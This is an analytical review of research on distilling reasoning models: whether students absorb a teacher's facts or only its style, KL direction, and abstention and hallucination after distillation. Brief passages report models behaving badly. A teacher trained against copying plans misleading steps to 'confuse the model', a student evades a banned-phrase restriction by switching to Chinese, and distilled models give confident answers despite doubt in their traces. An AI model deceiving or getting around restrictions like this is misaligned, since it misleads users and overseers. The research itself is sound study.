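If a student learned its teacher's facts as well as its way of reasoning, it would have less need to guess. The argument about better-informed teachers therefore assumes that students pick up the manner of a teacher's text more easily than the facts in it. Early evidence from students trained to imitate ChatGPT supported this assumption. Researchers later controlled exactly what the teacher knew and found that whether the assumption holds depends on how the student is trained.

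### Copies of ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's output. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 conversations users had shared online, 27,000 responses from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. A smaller one held 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia.

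The copies made a good impression at first. Crowd workers compared outputs without knowing which model had written them, and rated about 70% of the copies' outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31%, the results were less flattering:

| Training data | LLaMA, 7 billion | LLaMA, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Conversations with ChatGPT | 10% | 15% |
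| ChatGPT's short questions and answers | 22% | 27% |

The models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's outputs to be authoritative in tone before training and 98% afterward. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the trained model also used one 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. A second response from ChatGPT did so 83% of the time. In one example, a user asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. The best of the models gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely inaccurate.

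The lower scores are hard to interpret because the test counts exact matches, so a chatty answer can fail even if it contains the right name. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that conversational training conflicted with the test. The gain from the short questions may come from new facts or from practice at stating facts already stored in the expected form. The team favored the second explanation in general, because they thought fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to extract what it has already stored. Citing Schulman and Goldberg, they warned that imitating a better model could train the student to guess, but they did not measure guessing directly.

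Later work overturned one of their findings, that imitation did not improve programming or problem solving. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 difficult mathematics problems, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, and its score on a programming test rose from 48.9% to 57.0%. On MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, its score fell from 74.1% to 73.0%. So imitation can clearly transfer skill if the teacher writes out its reasoning. But we can't tell from a mathematics score whether the student learned new theorems or learned to make better use of those it already knew.

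### Lookup tables as facts

Tang and Yang designed an artificial task that separates the two. A fact in this task is a lookup table that assigns a random digit to each of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The model applies a table to two four-digit numbers, one position at a time. Table 3, for example, turns 1234 and 5678 into 9025. The prompt names the table but doesn't show its entries, so the model can answer only if it has stored them.

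Skill in this task means carrying out several lookups in the right order. Writing $a \circ_k b$ for the result of applying table $k$ to $a$ and $b$, a problem can have the form of a chain or a tree:

$$\text{chain: } ((a \circ_1 b) \circ_2 c) \circ_3 d \qquad\qquad \text{tree: } (a \circ_1 b) \circ_3 (c \circ_2 d)$$

Each step in a chain uses the result of the step before, while a tree requires the model to work out separate branches and then go back to an earlier result to combine them. The test problems had seven operations, which can be arranged in 429 different shapes. The model writes out every step before the final answer, so its response is a short reasoning trace.

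The students came from four open models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. Tang and Yang first taught them 20 of the 25 tables and how to solve chains, but held out the other five tables and all branching trees. They then made four teachers from each student. One learned the five held-out tables, one learned to solve trees, one learned both, and one was an unchanged copy used as a control. Each teacher was therefore the same size as its student and differed only in this extra training.

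Next came on-policy distillation with reverse KL, on 20,000 problems over three passes. The students of the table teacher worked on chains that used the held-out tables, and the students of the tree teacher worked on trees that used familiar ones. The results are averages over the four models:

| Test after distillation | One answer, most probable tokens | At least one of 32 samples right |
|---|---|---|
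| Trees of shapes absent from all training | 79.1% | 88.1% |
| Held-out tables, single step | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Held-out tables, seven-step chain | 0.5% | 2.6% |

Students of the control teacher solved only 0.7% of the new trees and 0.03% of the single steps. The tree teacher passed on far more than the table teacher did. Its students could handle shapes they had never seen, so they had learned a general skill.

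Still, 13.1% somewhat understates what the students learned about the tables, because an answer counts only if all four digits are right. A student that got 60% of digits right, with independent errors, would score 13%. A seven-step chain is even harder because it takes 28 lookups, so a student that got 90% of them right would solve only about 5% of chains. Results also varied by model, with Gemma-2-2B reaching 33% on single steps. Yet the students had plenty of practice, since the published mix of problems implies that each entry in the held-out tables should have come up roughly 1,300 times during distillation.

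One printed trace shows this partial learning. In a seven-step chain, a Qwen3-4B student of the table teacher forms every step properly, carries each result correctly into the next step, and puts the final answer between the required markers. But the looked-up numbers are wrong. In one step, the student writes 0135 where the table gives 8135. Across the test chains, the format was always correct, but most lookups were wrong. The invented date for the Teton Dam similarly appears in a well-formed trace.

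The trace illustrates the argument well but is weak evidence for it. The student had learned to fill in steps like these before distillation, and the task gave it no way to abstain, so the experiment can't show whether distillation made the student more willing to answer.

### Facts from 2026

Tang and Yang also ran a test in ordinary language. They collected 809 questions about facts that became public in 2026, after Qwen3-4B's training data ended. They trained one teacher on these questions and answers, and another on worked solutions to competition mathematics problems. For distillation, they used the same 809 questions as prompts for facts, and 799 mathematics problems that did not overlap with the 201 in the test.

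| Model | 2026 facts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 11.25% | 17.41% |
| Facts teacher | 84.55% | 13.93% |
| Mathematics teacher | 12.24% | 43.78% |
| Student of the facts teacher | 9.64% | 19.40% |
| Student of the mathematics teacher | 10.75% | 23.88% |

The student of the facts teacher practiced on the test questions, and its teacher could answer most of them, but after training it answered 13 fewer correctly than before. The student of the mathematics teacher solved 13 more problems than before, a modest gain, but on problems it had not practiced. The student of the facts teacher also solved four more mathematics problems, so part of the gain may be noise or a general effect of training.

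### When the student does learn the facts

The failure to learn facts depended on the direction of the KL divergence. When Tang and Yang replaced reverse KL with forward KL, single-step accuracy on the held-out tables rose from 11% to 54% in Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% in Gemma-2-2B. Who wrote the text made little difference, since forward KL on text written by the teacher gave 54% and 93%.

Tang and Yang's explanation is that reverse KL, weighted by the student's own probabilities, gives very little weight to a right answer that the student considers almost impossible. The gradients make the point more exactly. Let $z_v$ be the score (logit) that the student gives to token $v$. Apart from the learning rate, one training step pushes this score up by

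$$\text{forward: } p_T(v) - p_S(v)$$

$$\text{reverse: } p_S(v)\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) - \log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}\right]$$

Suppose the right digit is 8, and the teacher gives it a probability of 99.1% and each of the other nine digits 0.1%. If the student gives 8 a probability of 0.1% and divides the rest evenly among the other digits, forward KL pushes it toward 8 with a strength of 0.99, and reverse KL with a strength of 0.01. Reverse KL penalizes this student heavily for its wrong digits, but because the teacher gives them all the same probability, the penalty barely pushes the student toward 8.

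If the student gives every digit 10%, the pushes are 0.89 and 0.62, a much smaller difference. The explanation therefore works well for answers to which the student gives almost no probability, and less well for answers to which it gives a modest one. According to Tang and Yang, the students trained with reverse KL were still spreading their probability over several candidates at the end of training, so something else may also have held them back.

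Developers can teach a student both facts and skills. With ToDi, a method that mixes the two directions of KL token by token, Qwen3-4B scored 64% on the held-out tables and 86% on new trees, better than with either direction alone. Two other mixtures scored at most 14% on the tables. Text written by the student mainly helped with skill. In both models and with both directions of KL, it raised the average probability the student gave to correct solutions of new trees.

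Facts and skills also seem to change the weights differently. The updates from the table teacher and the tree teacher were almost at right angles, with cosine similarities between 0.004 and 0.046. When Tang and Yang kept the same teacher and changed only the direction of the KL divergence, the similarity was between 0.48 and 0.82. In Qwen3-4B, learning facts changed the last layers most, and learning to solve trees changed mainly the early and middle ones.

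### What this means for reasoning traces

Ordinary trace distillation is closer to forward KL because its loss is a sampled version of it. If the teacher writes token $v$, the next-token loss pushes that token's score up by $1 - p_S(v)$. The push is strongest when the student gave the token a very low probability, which is when reverse KL pushes least. For example, Tang and Yang's table teachers learned the five tables from written solutions with the next-token loss, at a higher learning rate than the students later used, and answered every single-step question correctly.

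So the result for reverse KL leaves open the possibility that DeepSeek's students learned facts from R1's traces. They may well have learned those that recurred often, such as common theorems or the names of standard algorithms. They are less likely to have learned rare facts, since two or three passes over a single trace are far fewer than the roughly 1,300 repetitions in the experiment with tables.

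A student can thus learn facts that appear repeatedly in its training, so the argument about better-informed teachers applies mainly to facts that are missing from the traces or appear too rarely for the student to learn them. Tang and Yang's experiment doesn't cover such facts, because all five held-out tables were used in distillation. To test them, one could add a sixth table that is left out of all training, give the model the option to say that it doesn't know the table, and count how often it does so before and after distillation.

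### Facts the teacher is unsure of

The table teachers knew every entry with near certainty. Real teachers are unsure of many rare facts, and this can change how forward KL compares with ordinary training. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, studied a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning in which a model continues to predict existing text, but from a smaller and better selection. Their student was OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. It now trained on another 60 billion with a combined loss:

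$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here the teacher only supplied its probabilities for each next token in the existing text, and $\alpha$ set their weight. The table gives averages with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and $\alpha = 0.5$. The figures for the two KL directions are calculated from the published scores.

| Training | Reasoning | Factual recall |
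|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss only | 26.1% | 30.3% |
| With forward KL | 36.1% | 29.0% |
| With reverse KL | 38.8% | 28.5% |

The teacher's probabilities greatly improved reasoning but slightly slowed the learning of facts. This didn't happen when the team trained a student from scratch on the same mixture of text. There, moderate use of forward KL improved both. He and colleagues trace the difference to three causes:

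1. The teacher was more confident about mathematics and instructions than about general web text. Where it was confident, its first choice also matched the actual next token more often.
2. By the end of pre-training, the student had already learned most of the facts the teacher was sure of. The team sorted facts into fifths by the teacher's confidence. The student knew 67% of those in the most confident fifth and only 5% in the least confident. The facts it still had to learn were therefore mostly ones that the teacher was unsure of as well.
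3. On such facts, the teacher's probabilities weaken the lesson in the text. If the teacher gives the right token almost no probability, only the next-token part of the loss still pushes toward it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, that is about half the usual push, and the team measured about half for the least certain facts.

This only appears to contradict Tang and Yang's finding that forward KL helped with facts. They compared it with reverse KL, using a teacher that knew all the answers, whereas the teacher in He et al. often didn't know, and the comparison was with training on the actual text. Forward KL still did slightly better than reverse KL on factual recall in He et al.'s experiment.

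The proposed remedy is to use the teacher only for the 20% of tokens where it is most confident, and to train on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. This raised reasoning to 44.7% and left recall at 29.3%. After the usual fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, recall was slightly higher than in the model trained without a teacher.

In trace distillation, the teacher writes all the text the student trains on. When the teacher is unsure which of several dates is right, it still has to write one of them, and the student trains on that date as though the teacher had been certain. The student could learn of the doubt only from many traces on the same question. The teacher may also lack the same knowledge as the student. For many of the facts that a well-trained small model is missing, a teacher seven times its size was not sure either. DeepSeek-R1 is much larger than that, so its advantage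 over its students is probably greater.

### The form of traces and their content

Several studies altered reasoning traces to find out which parts of them matter to the student. Li, Cao and colleagues took 4,618 correct traces on mathematics from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, changed them in various ways, and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests:

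| Traces used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Two-thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

Li, Cao and colleagues replaced half of the digits with random ones, producing absurd statements like "1 + 1 = 3", but the student still kept most of its gain. It lost nearly all of that gain when the steps were out of order. They conclude that students learn the structure of the reasoning much more than the content of single steps, as we would expect if manner transfers more easily than facts. But the student already knew how to add, so it had good reason to ignore a false sum, and it may have no such basis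 for ignoring a false or unfamiliar date.

*Style over Substance*, by Lippmann and Yang (2025), describes an experiment that varied the teacher. They had GPT-4o, a model without special training in reasoning, write solutions in the style of DeepSeek-R1. The prompt asked for frequent second thoughts and listed phrases to signal them, such as "Wait", "Let me double-check" and "What if". They kept about 18,000 traces that reached the right answer. Scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, were as follows:

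| Training data | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Ministral, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| R1's traces | 68.4% | 78.2% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o's traces in R1's style | 64.2% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
| The same style, leading to wrong answers | 48.2% | 62.8% | 80.2% |
| Questions and answers without traces | 40.6% | 56.2% | 78.8% |

For the two smaller students, GPT-4o's imitation reasoning traces worked almost as well as real ones. After training on the imitations, the largest student solved 14 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, although GPT-4o solved only 5 with the same prompt. The student can't have copied that ability from GPT-4o, so the traces probably brought out an ability it already had. Lippmann and Yang don't claim that style alone is enough. Even the traces with wrong answers contain correct reasoning until near the end.

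### Counting the phrases

Student models quickly pick up a teacher's typical phrases. Li, Cao and colleagues counted expressions such as "wait" and "alternatively" in responses to the AIME problems. They found none before training and an average of 261 per response after training on QwQ's traces. The responses also grew from 825 tokens to nearly 16,000, so the rate after training was about 16 per thousand tokens.

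Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, got a similar result with only 920 traces from R1. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, rarely used "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps", but after distillation the student used them much as R1 does. Distillation can also make a behavior less common. The chemistry student in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* almost stopped backtracking, matching its teacher.

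A student can pick up a teacher's phrases without learning what they are for. After Li, Cao and colleagues trained a student on reasoning traces with the steps shuffled, more than 92% of its responses began with an expression like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before it had written anything to reconsider. It also referred to earlier calculations and cases that did not exist.

With intact traces, however, a student can learn to check its work, not only to repeat the phrases that go with checking. Hu, Lu and colleagues blocked their student from writing the typical expressions of second thoughts. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, still about three times the base model's 16.8%. It also got around the ban, for instance by expressing the same second thoughts in Chinese. Checking is useful in mathematics because a model can find a mistake by redoing the calculation. A model gains little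 from checking a date it has never stored, though it can still write that it has checked it.

None of these studies separately counts phrases that present a statement as a memory, such as "I recall that". Such a count would be more direct evidence about the transfer of facts, especially if it were paired with how often the recalled statements were true. If students used the phrase as often as their teacher but were right much less often, they would have learned the phrase without the teacher's knowledge of the facts.

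### Length without judgment

A study of trace length comes closer to this kind of measurement. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether distilled models know when a problem needs more thought. They compared DeepSeek-R1, its six students and the instruction-tuned versions of the students' base models on arithmetic, logic and everyday causal judgments. They also had data on how long people took to solve each problem.

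R1 wrote longer traces for the problems that took people longer, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.53 for the models without distillation and only 0.34 for the students. The students wrote about as much as R1 on average, but they don't seem to have learned when to write more. Their average accuracy still rose from 85.7% to 90.0%, so the longer traces were of some use.

Hu, Peng and colleagues also report that distillation multiplied the average number of tokens divided by accuracy by a constant factor of about 2.44, however hard the problem was, but their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. The factor comes from a line fitted to averages for six pairs of models, so it is weak evidence about individual problems. A constant factor would also have left the correlation between response length and how hard people found the problems unchanged, because they calculated it from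 the logarithm of the length, and multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same amount to each logarithm. Since the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.34, the students must have lengthened some responses much more than others, in a way that had little to do with how hard people found the problems.

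## What distilled reasoning models get wrong

Hu, Peng and colleagues' student models became more accurate after distillation, but the test problems required reasoning more than stored facts. On closed-book tests of facts, distilled models have mostly done worse than the models they started from. Yao and colleagues compared four of DeepSeek's six student models, and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, with their starting models, using SimpleQA for rare facts and TriviaQA for more common ones.

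### Accuracy before and after distillation

| Distilled model | SimpleQA, before | SimpleQA, after | TriviaQA, before | TriviaQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% | 3.9% | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% | 16.9% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1% | 5.2% | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% | 7.4% | 64.1% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.8% | 5.2% | 60.6% | 62.3% |

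The 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost by far the most accuracy. It got about 310 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions right before distillation and about 170 afterward. The other four models lost an average of 0.4 to 2.8 points across the two tests.

The 32- and 70-billion-parameter students lost almost a quarter of their right answers on SimpleQA, while their TriviaQA scores changed by only about a point. Forgetting could explain this pattern, because Kaplan and colleagues found that models more easily lose facts they recall only some of the time. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student doesn't fit this explanation, since it lost common facts and kept the rare ones.

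Yao and colleagues doubt that forgetting is the full explanation. The weights of GLM-4-Z1-32B, a reasoning model, had moved more than three times as far from their starting values as those of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but its scores rose. This is weak evidence, because the total distance the weights move is a poor guide to which old facts are harmed. Kaplan and colleagues got very different losses from the same number of new facts just by changing the names in them.

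Yao and colleagues' main conclusion is that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduces hallucination, while fine-tuning alone increases it. Four models trained with both steps scored higher on both tests than the models they were compared with. DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.7 points more than DeepSeek-V3 on SimpleQA and 2.2 more on TriviaQA.

That inference needs more control over the training than they had, because they worked with released models that differ in size, data and much else, as they acknowledge. Only one of the four comparisons, for GLM-4-Z1-32B, uses a base model from before the reasoning training, and there the gains were 0.6 and 2.7 points. For Qwen3-32B, they compared the finished model with its reasoning switched on and off, which measures the effect of reasoning while the model answers rather than the effect of training.

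Qwen3-14B is also in the wrong group. Yao and colleagues list it as trained by fine-tuning alone, but according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it first learned from text written by larger Qwen3 models and then went through on-policy distillation. That leaves four examples of plain trace distillation, all from DeepSeek and all trained on the same data.

A third group of models were trained with reinforcement learning without first being fine-tuned on traces. One of these, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA, and the other two lost 20.1 and 5.6 points. Because these models had no teacher to copy, a drop in factual accuracy after reasoning training is poor evidence that copying a better-informed teacher caused it.

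### What the scores leave out

Yao and colleagues used a grader that can mark an answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, but they published only the share of correct answers. The fall in that share from 7.2% to 3.9% could come from more wrong answers, more abstentions or both. Yang and colleagues' work on BARREL partly fills this gap for the 8-billion-parameter student. They found that it abstained on only 0.2% of factual questions, so nearly all of its failures in their tests were wrong answers.

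We don't have the matching figure for its starting model. Yao and colleagues showed each base model three solved examples so that it would answer in a usable form. For models with a chat format, they put the same examples in the user's message. With these examples in its prompt, the starting model may have almost never abstained. If so, distillation preserved the student's existing tendency to guess.

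Some failures came from repetition rather than guessing. Qwen3-32B checked wrong answers for "flaw repetition", in which a model keeps restating the same mistaken thought. It detected this in 9.7% of one distilled Qwen model's wrong answers on SimpleQA and 17.9% on TriviaQA, and in none of the outputs of two non-reasoning Qwen models. Such loops can run until the model has no room left to answer. If the 8-billion-parameter Llama student looped as often as this Qwen student, loops would affect about 9 in every 100 TriviaQA questions. The Llama student's accuracy fell by 16 points, so loops could explain a good part of the fall, although it might have got many of those questions wrong anyway.

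Yao and colleagues also measured calibration. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times, took the most common answer, and used its share of the ten as the model's confidence. The expected calibration errors were as follows, with the starting values calculated from the published differences:

| Model | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (trace distillation) | 0.112 | 0.127 |
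| Qwen3-14B (trace and on-policy distillation) | 0.110 | 0.183 |
| DeepMath-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning) | 0.146 | 0.120 |

The only model in the table that had trace distillation alone became just slightly worse calibrated. This is roughly what the theory of imitation predicts for confidence measured by repeated sampling. But the table has only one or two models per method, so we can't conclude much from it about the methods.

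Measuring confidence from ten samples also exaggerates it when a model is guessing. Suppose a student spreads its probability evenly over twenty answers, one of which is right. There is a 93% chance that some answer will come up at least twice in ten samples, which makes the measured confidence 20% or more even though the student has only a 5% chance of being right. A model that guesses on more questions will therefore have a larger calibration error, even when its underlying probabilities are reasonable.

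### Whether the model still registers doubt

Yao and colleagues also make the stronger claim that fine-tuning on traces partly removes information about uncertainty from the model's internal state. They trained a probe to predict from that state, at the end of a question, whether the model would answer correctly. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they report that the probe's accuracy fell from 63.2% to 47.2%.

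Those figures match the model's own TriviaQA scores before and after distillation. Nine of the ten figures in the probe table equal the TriviaQA accuracy of the model in question. They also make little sense as probe accuracies. The table gives 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which answered 15.5% of the questions correctly, but a probe that always predicted "wrong" would have been right about 84.5% of the time. Someone probably copied the wrong numbers into the table. As published, the table provides no evidence that the uncertainty is gone.

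Other research suggests that it survives. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but fail to abstain when it can't. Shi and colleagues' probes also kept working after ordinary fine-tuning. Both results concern flawed questions, so they may not apply to a sound question about a fact the model never stored.

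A distilled model can express doubt in its trace but leave it out of its answer. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was asked who founded a jazz group, the Red Hot Peppers. It wrote in its trace that it thought the founder was Freddie Keppard, the listed answer, but that it wasn't entirely confident. Its final answer named Fred Hager without qualification.

### Abstention before and after

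*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of abstention. Its 20 datasets include over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly because they have no known answer, rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, depend on recent events, or leave out something essential. The datasets also contain ordinary questions, which are used to measure accuracy separately. Abstention recall is the share of questions a model declines among those it should decline. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

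| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, trained from it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1-32B, trained from it to reason | 80% | 43% |

Out of 100 questions that it should have declined, Llama answered 34 before distillation and 54 afterward. This is better evidence than a falling accuracy score because the starting model had already learned to abstain, the team counted abstentions directly, and accuracy went up, so the training had not simply broken the model. The original model had not been declining too much either, since most models rarely abstained on answerable questions.

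For comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, without any instruction training, had a recall of 49%. Distillation seems to have taken the model back to about that level. (A base model may fail to answer because it wanders off the subject, so its 49% is not necessarily a sign of caution.)

The test procedure could have pushed the reasoning models toward answering. Kirichenko and colleagues stopped the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and made the model give its final answer, which for s1.1 meant adding the words "Final Answer:". If the interruption were the cause, a tighter limit should have lowered abstention further. But when they tried limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens on four mathematics and science datasets, longer reasoning raised s1.1's accuracy and left its abstention unchanged or reduced it. The added words were present at every limit, so they could still have had some effect.

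As in the jazz example, the models expressed more uncertainty in their traces than in their answers, and the judge found many more signs of doubt when it read both. A prompt that described when to decline made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often. This is more encouraging than Yang and colleagues' result, in which a similar prompt had little effect on the 8-billion-parameter student.

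AbstentionBench does not test the argument's central case, though, in which the teacher knows something the student doesn't. Most of its questions have no good answer for any model, including the teacher. For example, nobody can work out how fast a ladder is sliding down a wall if the problem leaves out the ladder's length. A student that makes up the length has become too ready to answer, but that can't be because its teacher knew the missing number.

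### Overconfidence inherited from the teacher

*Distillation Traps and Guards* proposes that students copy a confidence their teachers acquired from rewards. It builds on Kalai and colleagues' *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which argues that the usual scoring makes guessing worthwhile. If only right answers earn points, even a 5% chance is worth taking. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right pays only when

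$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of $c = 3$ for wrong answers, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%. Reasoning models usually learn from rewards for correct answers, and if wrong answers carry no penalty, this training encourages guessing.

The argument about rewards is sound, but there is little evidence that students inherit the habit. *Distillation Traps and Guards* suggests this as a hypothesis to explain failures in an unusual group of students. Their teachers had gone through extra reinforcement learning that rewarded both correct answers and text to which a small model would assign low probability. This was meant to make the teachers impossible to copy, and it worked. One teacher, Qwen3-8B, kept its 84% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, but its 1.7-billion-parameter student fell from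 74% to 26% and also collapsed in mathematics.

In one published trace, an altered teacher model solves a simple arithmetic problem about eggs and then considers adding misleading steps to "confuse the model". Models distilled from such a teacher could fail for many reasons other than inherited overconfidence.

The same experiments included students of unaltered teachers. With forward KL, the 1.7-billion-parameter student did not show the collapse that prompted the hypothesis. It stayed at 74% on CommonsenseQA and rose from 30% to 46% on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge. Both tests are multiple-choice and give models little opportunity to abstain, so the student may have become more willing to guess without any sign of it in its scores.

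We should expect a model trained on such rewards to abstain less even before anyone distills it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with Tülu 3, a family of open models whose makers published a version after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards reduced abstention recall from 53% to 51% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67% to 66% in the 70-billion-parameter one. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. These differences are much smaller than the 20 and 28 points that separate the two distilled or fine-tuned reasoning models from their starting points. The team did not test DeepSeek-R1, so we can't tell whether it abstains as rarely as its student.

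A student can also inherit faults that have little to do with rewards or missing facts. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) compares translation models trained on a teacher's translations with models trained on the original data. The students hallucinated more. They also memorized more of the original training data, though they had never seen it directly. The models were the same size and differed in who wrote their training text, so this comparison is better controlled than one between a distilled model and the same model before distillation. In translation, the source sentence supplies most of the content, so a lack of stored facts is an unlikely cause of these faults.

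### Telling the two causes apart

A student model can inherit overconfidence from training examples in which the teacher was guessing. It can also become overconfident because of a knowledge gap, when it trains on examples in which the teacher knew the answer and the student didn't. The two problems can look identical in the trained student.

To find out which cause matters more, a researcher could sample the teacher and the student many times on every training question before distillation. If the teacher's answers disagree with each other, it is probably guessing, and if the student never gives the right answer, it probably hasn't stored it. The researcher could then train one copy of the student without the examples where the teacher guessed, and another without the examples that rely on facts the student lacks, keeping the number of examples equal. Whichever copy abstained more on new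 questions would point to the more important cause. None of the comparisons of released models described here includes this record of answers to the training questions.

DeepSeek's filter for correct traces can create a knowledge gap even when the teacher knows no more than the student. Suppose the teacher guesses an answer with a 20% chance of being right. If the developer takes four samples, there is a 59% chance that at least one is correct and ends up in the training set. The student is then trained only on correct guesses, as if the teacher had known the answer, when only the filter could identify it.

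### Traces that improve factual accuracy

Distillation doesn't always lower factual accuracy. In *Follow the Path*, Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025) collected reasoning traces from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on factual questions that take several steps to answer. They kept the 3,434 traces that led to the right answer, fine-tuned eight instruction-trained models with 0.36 to 32 billion parameters on these, and tested the models on six sets of factual questions.

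Accuracy rose in 40 of the 48 comparisons, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. Some gains were large, such as Qwen2.5-3B's rise from 39.6% to 49.5% on Mintaka, a set of varied general questions. There were also clear losses, such as Qwen2.5-32B's fall from 62.1% to 56.3% on WebQSP, another of the six tests.

On SimpleQA, the hardest of the six for these models, the average gain was only about half a point. Asking the untrained models to think step by step produced almost the same gain, so the students don't seem to have learned many rare facts or become much better at recalling them. Formatting may also explain part of the improvement on the other five. The graders looked for a final answer in a box, which the training traces always had. If there was no box, they used the last ten tokens, which could easily miss an untrained model's correct answer.

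These results are compatible with more guessing, because accuracy scores credit lucky guesses without penalizing wrong ones. Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas did not count abstentions. Their results are evidence against the simpler claim that training on a better-informed teacher's traces generally makes a model less accurate on factual questions.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) may explain why the results vary so much. It found that reasoning helps a model retrieve stored facts partly because it gives the model more computation, and partly because related facts in the trace make the right answer easier to find. But a made-up fact in the trace lowers the chance of a right answer. In a simulation that chose only traces that recalled facts and got them all right, expected accuracy rose by 12.2% on a checked version of SimpleQA and by 5.1% on EntityQuestions.

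A student that has learned to invent supporting facts could therefore get questions wrong even when it knows the answer. In the Teton Dam example, a student might have stored the correct date but still answer with a date in May because it had first invented a spring snowmelt. On a test, this would look like forgetting, although the date was still in the student's weights and the error came from the invented fact. One could check by having the same student answer each question with and without a trace. If it gave the right date only without one, the trace would be the cause of the error.

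### Few rare facts in the traces

The mathematics and code that dominate DeepSeek's training set contain few obscure dates or names. This is a problem for any explanation that says the student learned to guess by copying facts it didn't know, because it is unclear where the student would have seen such facts.

One possible answer is the general part of the data, which includes questions of fact. It supplies only a small share of the tokens but has about 178,000 samples, and it might not take many to change how often a model declines to answer. Becker and colleagues made a model decline far more requests by editing a training set of only a few thousand responses. A few thousand factual answers among DeepSeek's samples could conceivably have made the distilled models decline less often, though the several hundred thousand examples of other kinds could have weakened the effect.

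If the student learned in mathematics to skip steps that only its teacher could safely skip, it might also answer too confidently in other subjects. It is unknown whether this makes it more likely to state a date it never learned.

The remaining explanation doesn't require a gap between teacher and student. DeepSeek kept only reasoning samples with correct answers, so almost every problem in this part of the student's training data had an answer, and almost every trace reached it. A student could learn from this alone that questions have answers and that its task is to produce one. Kirichenko and colleagues' results on mathematics fit this explanation best. They deleted the information needed to solve ordinary math problems, and the distilled models abstained less than their starting models on these too. The teacher couldn't have known the deleted information either. They saw a related effect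 in Tülu 3, which became worse at noticing missing context during supervised fine-tuning, and they suspect that the training data contained too few problems with missing context.

I would therefore put more weight on the lack of unanswerable questions than on unknown facts as an explanation for AbstentionBench.

 That doesn't rule out a separate effect on rare facts, which those datasets hardly test.

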